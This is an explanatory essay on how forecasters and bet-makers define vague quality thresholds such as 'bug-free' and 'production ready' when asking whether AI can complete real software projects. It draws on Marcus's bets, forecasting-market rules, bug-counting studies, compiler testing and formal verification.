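# Vague quality thresholds in questions about whether AI can finish real projects

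## What a quality threshold is and why "no bugs" is hard to judge

A quality threshold is the standard a piece of work must meet to count as finished. People who forecast AI progress, or who report that an AI has completed a real project, tend to state the threshold in a short phrase such as "no bugs" or "production ready", and readers apply these phrases differently. For example, in the 2022 piece *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI methods, predicted that no AI in 2029 would "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a "natural language specification" (a description in ordinary words) or through exchanges with a non-expert user. He added that gluing together code from existing libraries (ready-made code that other programmers have published) does not count.

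Suppose an AI writes a 12,000-line invoicing program from a shopkeeper's description. The program does everything the shopkeeper wanted, but it crashes when someone types a date in an unusual format. One careful reader says it isn't bug-free because the crash is a bug. Another says it should pass, because any professional's first version has a few faults like this and Marcus can't have meant to hold a machine to a higher standard than a person. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten were already having this argument in June 2022. One pointed out that humans don't consistently write 10,000 lines without bugs either. Another suggested reading the phrase charitably, as "no catastrophic bugs", and a third replied that even "non-functional" is fuzzy, since plenty of software in daily use works for most purposes and fails badly at a few.

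The disagreement has since moved from hypothetical programs to actual models. Marcus reused the sentence almost word for word as one of ten tasks in a later bet. *2025 in ai predictions*, a yearly review by jessicata on the forum LessWrong, credited AI with perhaps one of the ten, reading comprehension. A commenter on the review quoted the coding task and replied that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 "can probably pass this one". In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten. None of the three writers pointed to a particular program and explained why it passed or failed, so it is hard to tell how much of the dispute is about the models and how much is about the meaning of "bug-free".

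Marcus had meant the sentence to reduce vagueness. Musk had just said that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. But Marcus thought AGI was "pretty vague" and proposed to "operationalize" it, which means replacing a vague phrase with a rule based on something people can observe or measure. He adapted a text that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had written for someone working with Metaculus, a forecasting website, and listed five things AI would not manage in 2029: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen, write the code, and turn mathematical proofs into a form suitable for symbolic verification. Musk would win if AI managed at least three. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other backers brought the pool to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in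 *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, called the conditions "very specific". Musk had not answered by then. The letter named no judge and left the ground rules for the two men to agree later.

### Vagueness and ambiguity

A phrase like "bug-free" is both vague and ambiguous, and the two faults need different fixes. A term is vague if it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, and ambiguous if it has several meanings. The encyclopedia's entry on ambiguity gives the stock example of "heap", which is vague because nobody can find the boundary between a heap and a few grains, but isn't ambiguous.

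The word "stable" is vague when applied to software. A program that crashes every hour is not stable, and one that crashes once in ten years is. Somewhere between them the word stops applying, but no particular crash rate marks the change, and one extra crash a year never seems to make the difference. Measuring the crash rate more exactly won't help, because the rate isn't in doubt.

Judges of a borderline case therefore disagree. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives a simple model of this for the word "tall". The threshold for tallness follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the probability that a man counts as tall is the probability that the threshold falls below his height. That probability is 16% at 175 cm, 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm. The same model can describe a panel of software reviewers who each forgive a slightly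 different number of crashes. The choice of reviewer doesn't affect the verdict on a very good or very bad program, but a program near the middle has a roughly 50% chance of passing, so a forecaster who knows everything about the program still can't predict the verdict.

The word "bug" is ambiguous. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) read 7,401 resolved reports from the issue trackers of five open-source projects, the databases where users and developers record problems and requests. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% led to something other than a fix to faulty code, such as an improvement, a new feature, a documentation change or a code cleanup. They attribute these misclassifications mostly to reporters and developers understanding "bug" differently. In one case, a user complained that the web server Tomcat ignored a setting, and the developers responded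 by correcting the setting's spelling in the manual. The user presumably thought the software had a bug, but the developers thought it worked correctly.

A writer can fix an ambiguity by stating which meaning was intended, for example that a fault in the manual does not count as a bug. A vague term has no hidden line to reveal, so the writer has to draw one. According to the philosophers' entry on vagueness, someone who stipulates a sharp cut-off is departing from the word's ordinary meaning for a special purpose, and so doesn't have to defend the cut-off's exact location. The cut-off should be simple, useful and reasonably faithful to the clear cases. "At most two crashes in a month of normal use" is neither true nor false as an account of "stable", but it is a decent rule if people can check it and if obviously good and obviously bad programs fall on the expected sides.

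### Why nobody can observe "no bugs"

"Bug-free" is harder to judge than "stable", because a tester can demonstrate a bug but can't demonstrate that none remain. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, took 20 actively developed open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected the bugs already present that the maintainers (the people responsible for each project's code) fixed over the next 18 months. There were 2,457, or about 22 for every 10,000 lines. Extrapolating from the pace of repairs, Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would fix between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten years. So the number of bugs an inspector would report depends heavily on how long the inspector waits, and even mature projects with thousands of tests have many bugs.

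Searching harder finds more bugs but can still miss most of them. When Paina and colleagues had AI coding agents audit a whole project in one go, the agents found under 1% of the bugs that maintainers went on to fix. When they split the project into small groups of files, the best of the ten models they tried, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8%. A clean report from an AI auditor of that generation is therefore weak evidence that code has no bugs.

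The agents did report thousands of other faults, and most of these seem to be real. A panel of AI judges, told to build a working demonstration of each fault, confirmed about 85% of a sample. Yet at their current pace, the maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the valid ones unrepaired for at least a decade. A forecast therefore depends a good deal on whether "bug" means any behaviour that is demonstrably wrong or only behaviour the maintainers would bother to correct, which is a much shorter list.

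Paina and colleagues also checked how far a human and an AI agree about individual bugs. On 100 of the maintainers' bugs, the human rejected 12 as incorrect entries and the AI rejected 17, with only 6 in common. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.29. On the faults that agents had reported, the human and the AI panel agreed on 93% of the cases that neither found inconclusive, with a kappa of 0.77. The two exercises differ in several ways, including that the first also involved checking dates and locations in the code, so I conclude only that judges probably agree more readily about a fault that someone can reproduce than about a written description of one.

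When the work starts from a description in ordinary language, it may also be unclear what counts as a bug, because a bug is a departure from what the program ought to do and the description may not specify that. If the shopkeeper wants a reminder to go out "after 30 days", a program that counts working days is correct only if "days" means working days. The software engineer Marc Brooker (2025), who expects natural language to form the core of future programming languages, concedes that its ambiguity is "a real problem".

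### Five things a question must fix

A question about whether AI can finish real projects has a clear answer only if it specifies the size and kind of project, the quality threshold, the reliability level (the success rate over repeated attempts or many projects), what human help is allowed, and who judges the result. Marcus's sentence leaves most of these unspecified.

| To fix | Marcus's wording | Fixed or open |
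|---|---|---|
| Size and kind of project | more than 10,000 lines, not glued together from libraries | Size fixed, kind open |
| Quality threshold | "bug-free" | Open |
| Reliability level | "reliably" | Open |
| Human help allowed | a description, or interactions with a non-expert | Helper's expertise fixed, amount of help open |
| Who judges | none | Open |

The line count is definite, though the same program can take many more lines in one programming language than in another. The kind of project probably matters more. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, a betting market built on Marcus's sentence, accepts an AI that can write a website even if it can't write an efficient optimizing compiler. Its creator dropped the exclusion of libraries, unsure whether Marcus wanted 10,000 lines of assembly, the language closest to the machine's own instructions,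 and noticed that "in 2029" could mean the start or the end of the year.

"Reliably" could mean almost any success rate. On another market, Manifold's *Will an AI system be able to fully refactor*, which concerned codebases of more than 10,000 lines, traders asked the creator what rate was required, and the creator said about 95% across common programming languages. (To refactor code is to reorganize it without changing what it does.) Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* proposes a question about software tasks that take humans eight hours or more, and sets the rate at 50%. An AI that fails a third of the time would easily meet Khoja's standard but fall far short of the Manifold market's.

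Details about how much human help is allowed can decide the answer on their own. A "natural language specification" might be one line or, as an Astral Codex Ten reader remarked, a list of five hundred requirements, and the longer it is, the more of the work a human has already done. The same reader wondered whether the AI may ask clarifying questions. Marcus allows a non-expert to interact with the AI, but it is unclear for how long, or whether that person may report crashes and ask for repairs. The refactoring traders wanted to know how many lines a human could change and whether repeated runs were acceptable.

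The choice of judge matters most where the other four are loose, because the judge then decides whatever the wording left out. Marcus's later bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage on the ten tasks leaves the decision to a panel with broad discretion.

### Forecasts, tests and other basic terms

A forecasting question consists of a question about a future event and its resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it. The resolver is the person, panel or institution that applies those rules. If the rules prove unworkable, the resolver can annul the question, which closes it without an answer and leaves every forecast unscored. In *When will a free and public AI be able to write*, LordNPython (2023) asked Metaculus forecasters about working programs of at least 50,000 lines, and the question was annulled.

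On Metaculus, participants enter probabilities and the site combines them. On Manifold, they trade with play money. A "yes" share pays 1 if the market's creator answers yes and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.80 means a probability of 80%. A trader who believes the chance is 90% expects to gain 0.10 on each share bought at that price, and buying pushes the price up. The Manifold market on Marcus's sentence stood at 80% in July 2025. That figure is the probability that the creator will answer yes, and it equals the probability of bug-free code only if the creator's rules match what the reader means by "bug-free".

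A benchmark, such as PROBE, is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring procedure, which lets researchers compare AI systems. Many benchmarks use an automated grader, a program that marks work as passed or failed, usually by running tests on it. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, an AI has to recreate an existing program without access to the original code, and the grader then runs tests that the AI never saw. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. That is well over Marcus's 10,000, but the model was matching the behaviour of a finished program instead of working from a layman's description, and tests can only catch the faults they cover.

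Programmers who share a project usually submit changes as pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code that others can review. Merging a pull request adds the change to the project's main version. Merging is a visible form of acceptance, which is the decision by a maintainer, client or employer to use work as delivered, although maintainers often ask for corrections before they merge.

METR is a non-profit research organization that tests what AI systems can do without human help. It is best known for task horizons. An AI's task horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the AI is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. Khoja's threshold of eight hours at 50% is a task horizon, and Khoja names METR's evaluation as one way to settle whether an AI has met it.

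Estimates of when AI will finish real projects come mainly from three sources. Forecasting platforms pool many people's probabilities for one written question. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, for example, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025. Task-horizon studies test AI systems on tasks for which researchers have measured or estimated how long humans take. Surveys collect the judgement of people who use or study the tools. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey listed by jessicata, experts expect AI to assist with 18% of work hours by 2030, up from 2%.

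## Choosing what "no bugs" and "production ready" will mean

A question writer can replace "no bugs" with a workable rule in five main ways. One is to require zero defects, which is the literal reading. Another is to require that the software be fit for use after a period in service, which is closest to what most people mean by "production ready".

| Meaning | What the resolver observes | Cost of checking | How it fails |
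|---|---|---|---|
| Zero defects | A bug, if someone finds one; nothing can confirm that there are none | Unlimited | A "yes" is never final, and nearly all human software would fail |
| None found by a stated search | The report of a named tester or tool with a fixed budget | From minutes of computing to months of expert work | The answer depends on how good the searcher is |
| Correct relative to a written specification | A proof that a computer has checked | High for writing the specification and proof, low for rechecking | The specification can be wrong or leave things out |
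| No more defects than comparable human work | Bug counts for both versions under one procedure | A human version and two searches | The answer depends on which humans and which projects |
| Fit for use after a period in service | Crashes, complaints and repairs during real use | Months, plus real users | Light use hides faults, and the verdict comes late |

### Zero defects

People almost never meet the literal standard. Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* (2004) put the industry average at about 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered software, or 10 to 250 errors in a program of the size Marcus named. The PROBE projects fall within that range, with about 2.2 bugs repaired per thousand lines in 18 months and roughly 6 to 8 when extrapolated to ten years.

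Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, do no better, although much other software depends on them. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of eleven C compilers. Every compiler they tested, including ones that engineers use for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. According to *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019), developers fix hundreds of bugs a month in GCC and LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers.

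If bugs fall at random at a rate of *r* per thousand lines, the chance that a 10,000-line program has none is e^(−10*r*). At one bug per thousand lines, the bottom of McConnell's range, that chance is about 1 in 22,000. For an even chance of a clean program, the rate would have to be about one bug in every 14,000 lines. If "reliably" means 95% of the time, it would have to be about one in 195,000. Real bugs cluster, so clean programs are somewhat more common than this, but a writer who chooses zero defects is still asking for something much better than professional work. That is a legitimate thing to forecast, but it is a different question from whether AI can do a programmer's job.

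### None found by a stated search

A report that a search found no bugs can settle a question only if the question's writer has specified who searches, what tools they use, how long they have and what kinds of input they test.

The search by Yang and colleagues is a good example because they described it fully. They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. A second program compiles each one with several compilers, runs the compiled versions and compares their outputs. If the output from one compiler's version differs from the rest, that compiler probably has a bug.

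The choice of tool made a large difference. Yang and colleagues ran Csmith and four older generators for a week each on identical machines against the same compilers. Csmith triggered 86 distinct crashes, and the older tools triggered 9, 14, 20 and 33. A standard of "no crashes in a week of random testing" would therefore be much easier to meet with one of the older tools than with Csmith. The share of code that the tests run is also a poor substitute for naming the tool. GCC's own test suite ran about 75% of the compiler's lines, and adding 10,000 Csmith programs raised that by less than half a percentage point, yet Csmith kept finding bugs that the suite had missed.

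The number of clean runs also affects how much they show. Suppose a program fails on an unknown fraction *p* of uses, and a tester runs it *n* times, independently, without a failure. The probability of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that gives a clean record at least a 5% chance satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this *p* is about 3/*n* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

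After 300 clean runs, then, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. At a 1% failure rate, a shop that issued 1,000 invoices a day would get about ten wrong every day. To lower the bound to one failure in a thousand, the tester needs 3,000 clean runs. By the same arithmetic, an evaluator who wants to show with 95% confidence that an AI succeeds on at least 95% of projects needs about 60 successes in a row, and has to commission and inspect a 10,000-line program for each one.

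All of this assumes that the runs are independent draws from the situations in which the program will be used, and often they aren't. Three hundred runs on the same input amount to one trial, because an ordinary program does the same thing each time. If the 300 runs fall into ten families, such as ten date formats, and all the runs in a family pass or fail together, the tester has only ten trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 26%. The bound can also be too low if the developer tuned the program to the tests, or if the tests omit unusual cases, such as the date format that crashes the shopkeeper's program.

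Extra checkers help only if they make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which Knight and Leveson found many correlated errors among separately written versions of the same program. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, and they suspect this is because most of the bugs were in parts that differ a lot from one compiler to another. AI reviewers built on similar models may vary less, so five clean reports from a panel of them could be little stronger evidence than one.

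### How better bug-finders raise the standard

If the question doesn't name a tool, "none found" becomes a stricter standard as tools improve. This happened very quickly with the web browser Firefox. A chart in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* puts security fixes at 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Over the same months, Firefox's engineers began searching the code with AI. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, and that an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview then led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150.

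Two of the bugs Mozilla has published were 15 and 20 years old. Another was in code that researchers inside and outside the company had already fuzzed extensively, meaning they had tested it with many random inputs. Someone who searched that code with 2025 tools could honestly have reported finding no bugs.

Besides changing models, Mozilla built software that let the models write and run test cases to confirm suspected bugs before reporting them, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Even so, by Mozilla's breakdown, about 345 of April's 423 bugs came from the AI searches. The rest came from outside reports and older methods such as fuzzing.

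The way bugs are recorded also affects the counts. In Firefox 150, three public advisories together covered 316 bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, report that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug that its own staff find. They warn against judging security by the number of entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because companies don't have to register bugs they discover themselves. A question that resolves on "no CVEs" would therefore reward developers for not registering the bugs they find.

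Mozilla argued in April that a browser's defects are finite and that defenders are entering a world where they can find them all. If that is right, "none found by the best available tool" will eventually come close to "none", at least for security bugs. That hadn't happened by 27 October, when Firefox 159 was released with fixes for 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high-severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). The tools are further behind on ordinary bugs, as the PROBE results showed.

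A question writer can deal with this by freezing the search, for example by naming a model version, its instructions and a budget. But over time a frozen search becomes too easy to pass, because the AI that writes the program can run the same search before delivery and fix whatever it reports. A clean result is then weak evidence about the bugs that search can't find. Letting the resolver use the best tool available on the resolution date avoids this, but nobody can then know the threshold in advance. Which is better probably depends on how far away the resolution date is. A frozen search seems fine for a question that closes within a year, but for one about 2029 I expect the frozen tool to be badly out of date.

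Severity is easier to define. Mozilla rates a security bug as high if normal behaviour such as visiting a web page can trigger it, as moderate if the victim must take unusual and complex steps, and as low if it is annoying but far from harmful. Of the 271 bugs, 180 were high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A writer who reads "no bugs" charitably, as "no catastrophic bugs", could use a scale like this and allow any number of low-severity bugs.

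### Correct relative to a specification

In formal verification, an engineer writes down what the program should do in a precise mathematical language, then proves that the code does it for every possible input. A separate program, the proof checker, checks each step of the proof. The rule of three doesn't apply because the proof doesn't rely on a sample of runs.

CompCert, a C compiler that its developers verified in this way, is a good test of how much such a proof helps, because Yang and colleagues tested it with the same tool that had found bugs in every other compiler they tried. They found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, the part that first reads the source code, which the proof didn't yet cover. One made a compiled program treat −1 as larger than 1. They found another problem in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor,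 which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. A later tool rejected the resulting invalid instruction, so it never reached a user.

Tests with Csmith found none of the optimization bugs in CompCert's verified parts that they had found in all the other compilers. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, about six years of processor time testing the early 2011 version turned up no wrong code. This is strong evidence that the proof worked, although Csmith didn't generate programs with strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, among other features.

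A proof guarantees that the code matches the specification, but not that the specification matches what anyone wanted. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later wrote on his blog that confidence in CompCert depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the x86 processor are right. Before anything could be proved about the shopkeeper's program, someone would have to decide whether "after 30 days" means calendar days. If the AI makes that choice alone, it can produce a valid proof for a program that doesn't do what the shopkeeper wanted.

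Companies also often prove things about a model of the software instead of the software itself. For Cedar, a language that Amazon's cloud division uses for access rules, engineers wrote a model in the programming language and proof assistant Lean, proved security properties of the model, and then tested whether the production code behaved the same way. The link between the proof and the running program therefore depends on testing, so the rule of three applies again.

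AI has made proofs much easier to produce. In Tau Ceti, a project that builds a library of formalized mathematics, humans write the roadmaps, AI systems write and review the Lean code, and Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks the proofs. If this approach carries over to ordinary software, writing the specification will take the most work, because a person still has to decide what the program is for.

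### Does the Riemann proof count as bug-free code?

The most striking AI-written code of this kind is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, roughly 1,700 times the length Marcus asked for, which makes it worth checking against his wording.

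The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has a better claim to being "bug-free" than almost any other program. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the volunteers who maintain Lean's main mathematical library certified that experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of the checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) compiled all 175,187 files separately and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

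The proof also complies with the ban on gluing libraries together, because it uses one existing library and the 17 million lines don't include that library's code.

The other conditions are more doubtful. "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" is a natural-language specification, but Alpöge is an expert and guided the approach for much of the way, while Marcus allowed interactions only with a non-expert. The "reliably" condition is harder still to meet, because one success in one known attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. A literal-minded resolver could accept the proof as an instance of bug-free code of the required length, but not as evidence that AI produces such code reliably from a layman's description.

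Even if the proof had met every word of the coding task, it wouldn't be what Marcus was asking about. That task was about software that does something for a user. He listed translating mathematical proofs into a checkable form as a separate task, and the Riemann proof belongs there. A proof has no users, takes no unexpected input and doesn't have to keep running, and it is finished once it passes the checker. Most importantly, Claude had two things that the shopkeeper can't provide: an exact specification, since the formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Lean's library, and a checker that could verify any step along the way.

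Unlike a proof, software also has to be intelligible to the people who maintain it. When the Lean community certified the proof, nobody had a complete account of it in ordinary mathematical language. Two days after the release, Rubinstein published a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, but it left unproved thirteen hypotheses that the Lean code establishes. Mathematicians could be sure that the theorem was true before they understood why. A company that took over an invoicing program nobody fully understood would struggle to change the tax rate.

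The case shows that AI can now write far more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code if the specification is short and formal. Question writers who want "bug-free" to refer to business software should therefore name the kind of program, or a proof could lead to a "yes" they didn't intend.

### No more defects than comparable human work

Under a comparative threshold, the AI passes if its program has no more bugs than a professional's version. This addresses the complaint that Marcus's sentence sets a higher standard for machines than for people. A comparative threshold is also less affected by improvements in bug-finding tools, since a stronger tool will find more bugs in both programs. The main exception is when the AI has already used the same tool to fix its own program and the professional hasn't.

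"Human level" is hard to define because McConnell's range runs from 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines, so it could mean anything from 10 to 250 bugs in a 10,000-line program. Counting per line also favours wordy code, because an AI that writes 20,000 lines for a job that needs 10,000 can have twice as many bugs at the same rate. For most questions, it is better to give the AI and the human programmers the same job and compare the total bugs in their programs.

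Both programs must also go through the same search for bugs. Yang and colleagues reported 202 bugs in LLVM and 79 in GCC, but they gathered these over three years without a fixed procedure, so the totals don't show that LLVM was worse. Even when they ran the same million programs through many versions of both compilers, they weren't sure what to count. The rate of crashes is easy to game, since a compiler can avoid crashing by always reporting success. The number of distinct crashes depends on how many internal checks the developers wrote, so a program that checks itself more carefully can look worse. LLVM had about one check for every 100 lines, and GCC had one for every 250.

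Small differences are also mostly noise. Suppose the human version has 22 bugs and the AI version has 30. If bugs occur at random, the standard deviation of the difference is the square root of 22 + 30, or about 7, so a gap of 8 is weak evidence that the AI's work is worse. A question that compares a single pair of programs should specify a margin, such as "no more than one and a half times as many", and a better design would compare several pairs.

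### What "production ready" adds

A program can be nearly free of bugs and still be unfit to run a business on, for example if nobody can restore its data after a disk fails. Large companies check for such problems with a procedure called a production readiness review. According to an article from USENIX, an association for computing professionals, the review typically covers observability (whether operators can see what the system is doing), reliability, incident handling, scalability, security and disaster recovery.

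The best-known version comes from Google, where specialists called site reliability engineers run the most important services. *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes how these engineers review a service before they agree to take it over from its developers. One to three of them agree on goals with the developers and go through a checklist written for that service. They then help to fix the problems they find, train the rest of their team and take over step by step. This typically took two or three engineers six to nine months. A forecasting platform could hardly pay for that, so a question can rely on such a review only if a company would have done one anyway.

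Google's practice also shows that "production ready" isn't a single standard. The standard review was for services that had already launched, so a service could have real users for a long time before it passed. Many services are never reviewed, because they don't need high reliability. Reviewers also expect to find shortcomings and fix them with the developers. A question writer who adopts this standard has to state whether the AI's work must pass as delivered and, if not, who may fix it.

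ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for describing software quality, is broader. Its 2023 edition has nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability (roughly, ease of use), reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. The USENIX list leaves out functional suitability, which is whether the program does what its users need. A program that reliably sends out wrong invoices could therefore do well in a review that covered only the areas on that list. The ISO standard sets no pass marks, so "meets ISO/IEC 25010" has no definite meaning until someone adds them.

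The table sorts items from both sources by the kind of evidence that would settle them. Some of the Google items come from the *Launch Coordination Checklist*, which dates from about 2005.

| Evidence needed | Google's review and launch checklist | ISO/IEC 25010 |
|---|---|---|
| A test before launch | Capacity under heavy load; behaviour when a machine, rack or network link fails; restarting a server without affecting users; restoring a backup; errors reaching the central logs | Functional suitability (where someone has written the requirements down), performance efficiency, compatibility, much of flexibility |
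| Expert judgment | Whether an update affects an "unreasonably large" share of the system at once; whether alerts are "suitable"; the security design review | Security, maintainability, interaction capability, safety |
| Time in service | Number and severity of incidents; whether traffic forecasts for six months ahead were right; how well the emergency response works | Reliability, and maintainability once someone has to change the program |

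Checklist items that require judgment contain vague words themselves, so a checklist can reintroduce the problem it was meant to solve. A question writer can replace many of these words with numbers. "No update reaches more than 5% of servers in its first hour" is arbitrary, but two strangers would apply it the same way. Maintainability is harder to quantify than the other items, and the most practical evidence for it may be whether the people responsible for a project agree to merge the code.

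Time in service is the most convincing evidence, but it takes the longest to collect and proves less than it seems to. By the rule of three, 30 days without a crash are still compatible with an average of one crash every ten days, and even that limit holds only if the 30 days were typical. An invoicing program that runs through a quiet August hasn't been tested on the work that comes at the end of the tax year. The writer should therefore specify a minimum amount of use, such as 5,000 invoices for at least 20 customers, as well as a number of days.

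A waiting period also means the AI has to finish earlier. If a question closes on 31 December 2029 and requires three months in service, the AI has to deliver the program by the end of September. Someone will also repair faults during those months. If a human engineer does it, the program's record partly reflects that engineer's work, so the question should either leave all repairs to the AI or limit the hours humans spend on them.

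## Writing and resolving the question on a forecasting platform

Marcus's sentence about 10,000 lines of bug-free code has become a question on Metaculus, a market on Manifold and one of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. The people who wrote these versions dealt with its vague words differently.

### One sentence under three sets of rules

Metaculus kept both difficult words, "reliably" and "bug-free", in the title of its question. Each question's page on the site lists related questions with their latest estimates, which makes it possible to track this one over time. The estimate was 88% in September 2024, when the question was listed beside Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*. It was 90% a month later, beside Anthony's *Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030?*, and had reached 95% by autumn 2025.

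Hardly any professional code of that length is free of defects, so most of the forecasters presumably expect Metaculus to tolerate small faults. The 95% therefore reflects how strictly they expect the resolver to judge the code, as well as what they expect AI to be able to do.

The creator of the Manifold market dropped the term "bug-free", calling it "silly" and "untestable". The market instead resolves yes if an AI writes at least 10,000 lines of code with no more bugs than a human's version. If one program has many small bugs and the other has a few serious ones, the creator will judge subjectively which is better. Later clarifications say the creator would accept a test in which a human and an AI get the same request and both may ask follow-up questions, run tests and submit several versions, much as a hired consultant would. The AI only has to handle projects that a median programmer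 at a large technology company could do.

This is much easier to judge than "bug-free", but the creator dropped Marcus's other vague word, "reliably", without replacing it. The market's title has "reasonably", and the rules give no success rate.

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage kept the original wording and relied on judges to interpret it. Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. They choose the panel by mutual agreement, and its members have "broad discretion", may consult anyone and may take months to decide. The judges decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, defined as about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Nobody needs to have done the task, because Marcus and Brundage didn't want to rule out a success just because no company had a reason to attempt it.

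| | Metaculus question | Manifold market | Marcus–Brundage bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality threshold | "bug-free" (title) | No more bugs than a human's version | "bug-free" |
| Reliability level | "reliably" (title) | None stated | "reliably" |
| Deadline | Before 2030 | End of 2029 | End of 2027 |
| Who decides | Metaculus | The market's creator | An agreed panel |
| Estimate for this task | 95% in autumn 2025 | 80% in July 2025 | None |

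The cost limit makes judging difficult because the judges may have to decide whether an AI could have written bug-free code if someone had spent a million dollars on it, even though nobody did. Running all ten tests at the limit would cost $10 million in computing alone, while Marcus has staked only $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. The judges will therefore probably rely on whatever programs other people have produced.

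It is also unclear what the limit covers. It could be the cost of adapting an AI system to the task, which would make it an ordinary research budget. If it instead applies to each program separately, it allows $100 per line of code, enough to pay for a lot of debugging. The wording also allows an engineer to spend the ten person-weeks repairing the AI's mistakes, although the task description refers only to a non-expert user.

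### Twenty proofs out of twenty

The bet gives an exact success rate for only one task, converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus's original wording was "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, Marcus and Brundage amended the bet. The AI must now convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The proofs may quote only results that are already in formal libraries, or that someone can trace back to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages. The amendment leaves that number to be announced.

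Twenty out of twenty is a demanding standard. An AI that can convert 95% of such proofs would have about a 36% chance of passing (0.95^20). An AI would need a success rate of 96.6% to have an even chance.

Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, a market on the same task, requires success on only 75% of the mathematics proofs that appear in a large online archive that year. An AI with exactly that success rate would get all 20 proofs right in a 20-proof test about once in 300 attempts if the proofs were equally hard. The proofs probably aren't equally hard, because the bet excludes those that depend on results nobody has formalized yet.

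The coding task has no such amendment. The judges could use the same design and commission 20 programs from 20 descriptions, but they would still have to decide what counts as a bug.

Brundage offered odds of 10 to 1, which make sense only if he thought his chance of winning was at least 10/11 (about 91%). Both men will donate their stakes whoever wins, so the odds are mainly a way to state confidence. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance. At the same time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's original five tasks before 2030.

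These two Metaculus estimates are compatible. Brundage needs AI to complete eight of the ten tasks, two years sooner. Three of the ten are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, so he can't win unless AI manages at least one of those. Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten by the end of 2025, and jessicata judged that prediction correct.

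### Three questions that ran into trouble

LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write working programs* opened on Metaculus in June 2023 and could have run until 2050. The median forecast among its 38 forecasters was 28 July 2026 for programs of at least 50,000 lines. Metaculus annulled the question in June 2024, so nobody had to decide whether AI met that date. The posted result includes no reason, but several words in the title could be read in more than one way. "Free and public" could mean that the AI costs nothing to use or that anyone can download it, and a "working" program could be one that starts without crashing or one that does everything its user wanted.

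Metaculus annuls a question only when the facts are clear but the question doesn't specify how to count them. It resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the facts themselves remain unclear, and it doesn't score questions resolved either way.

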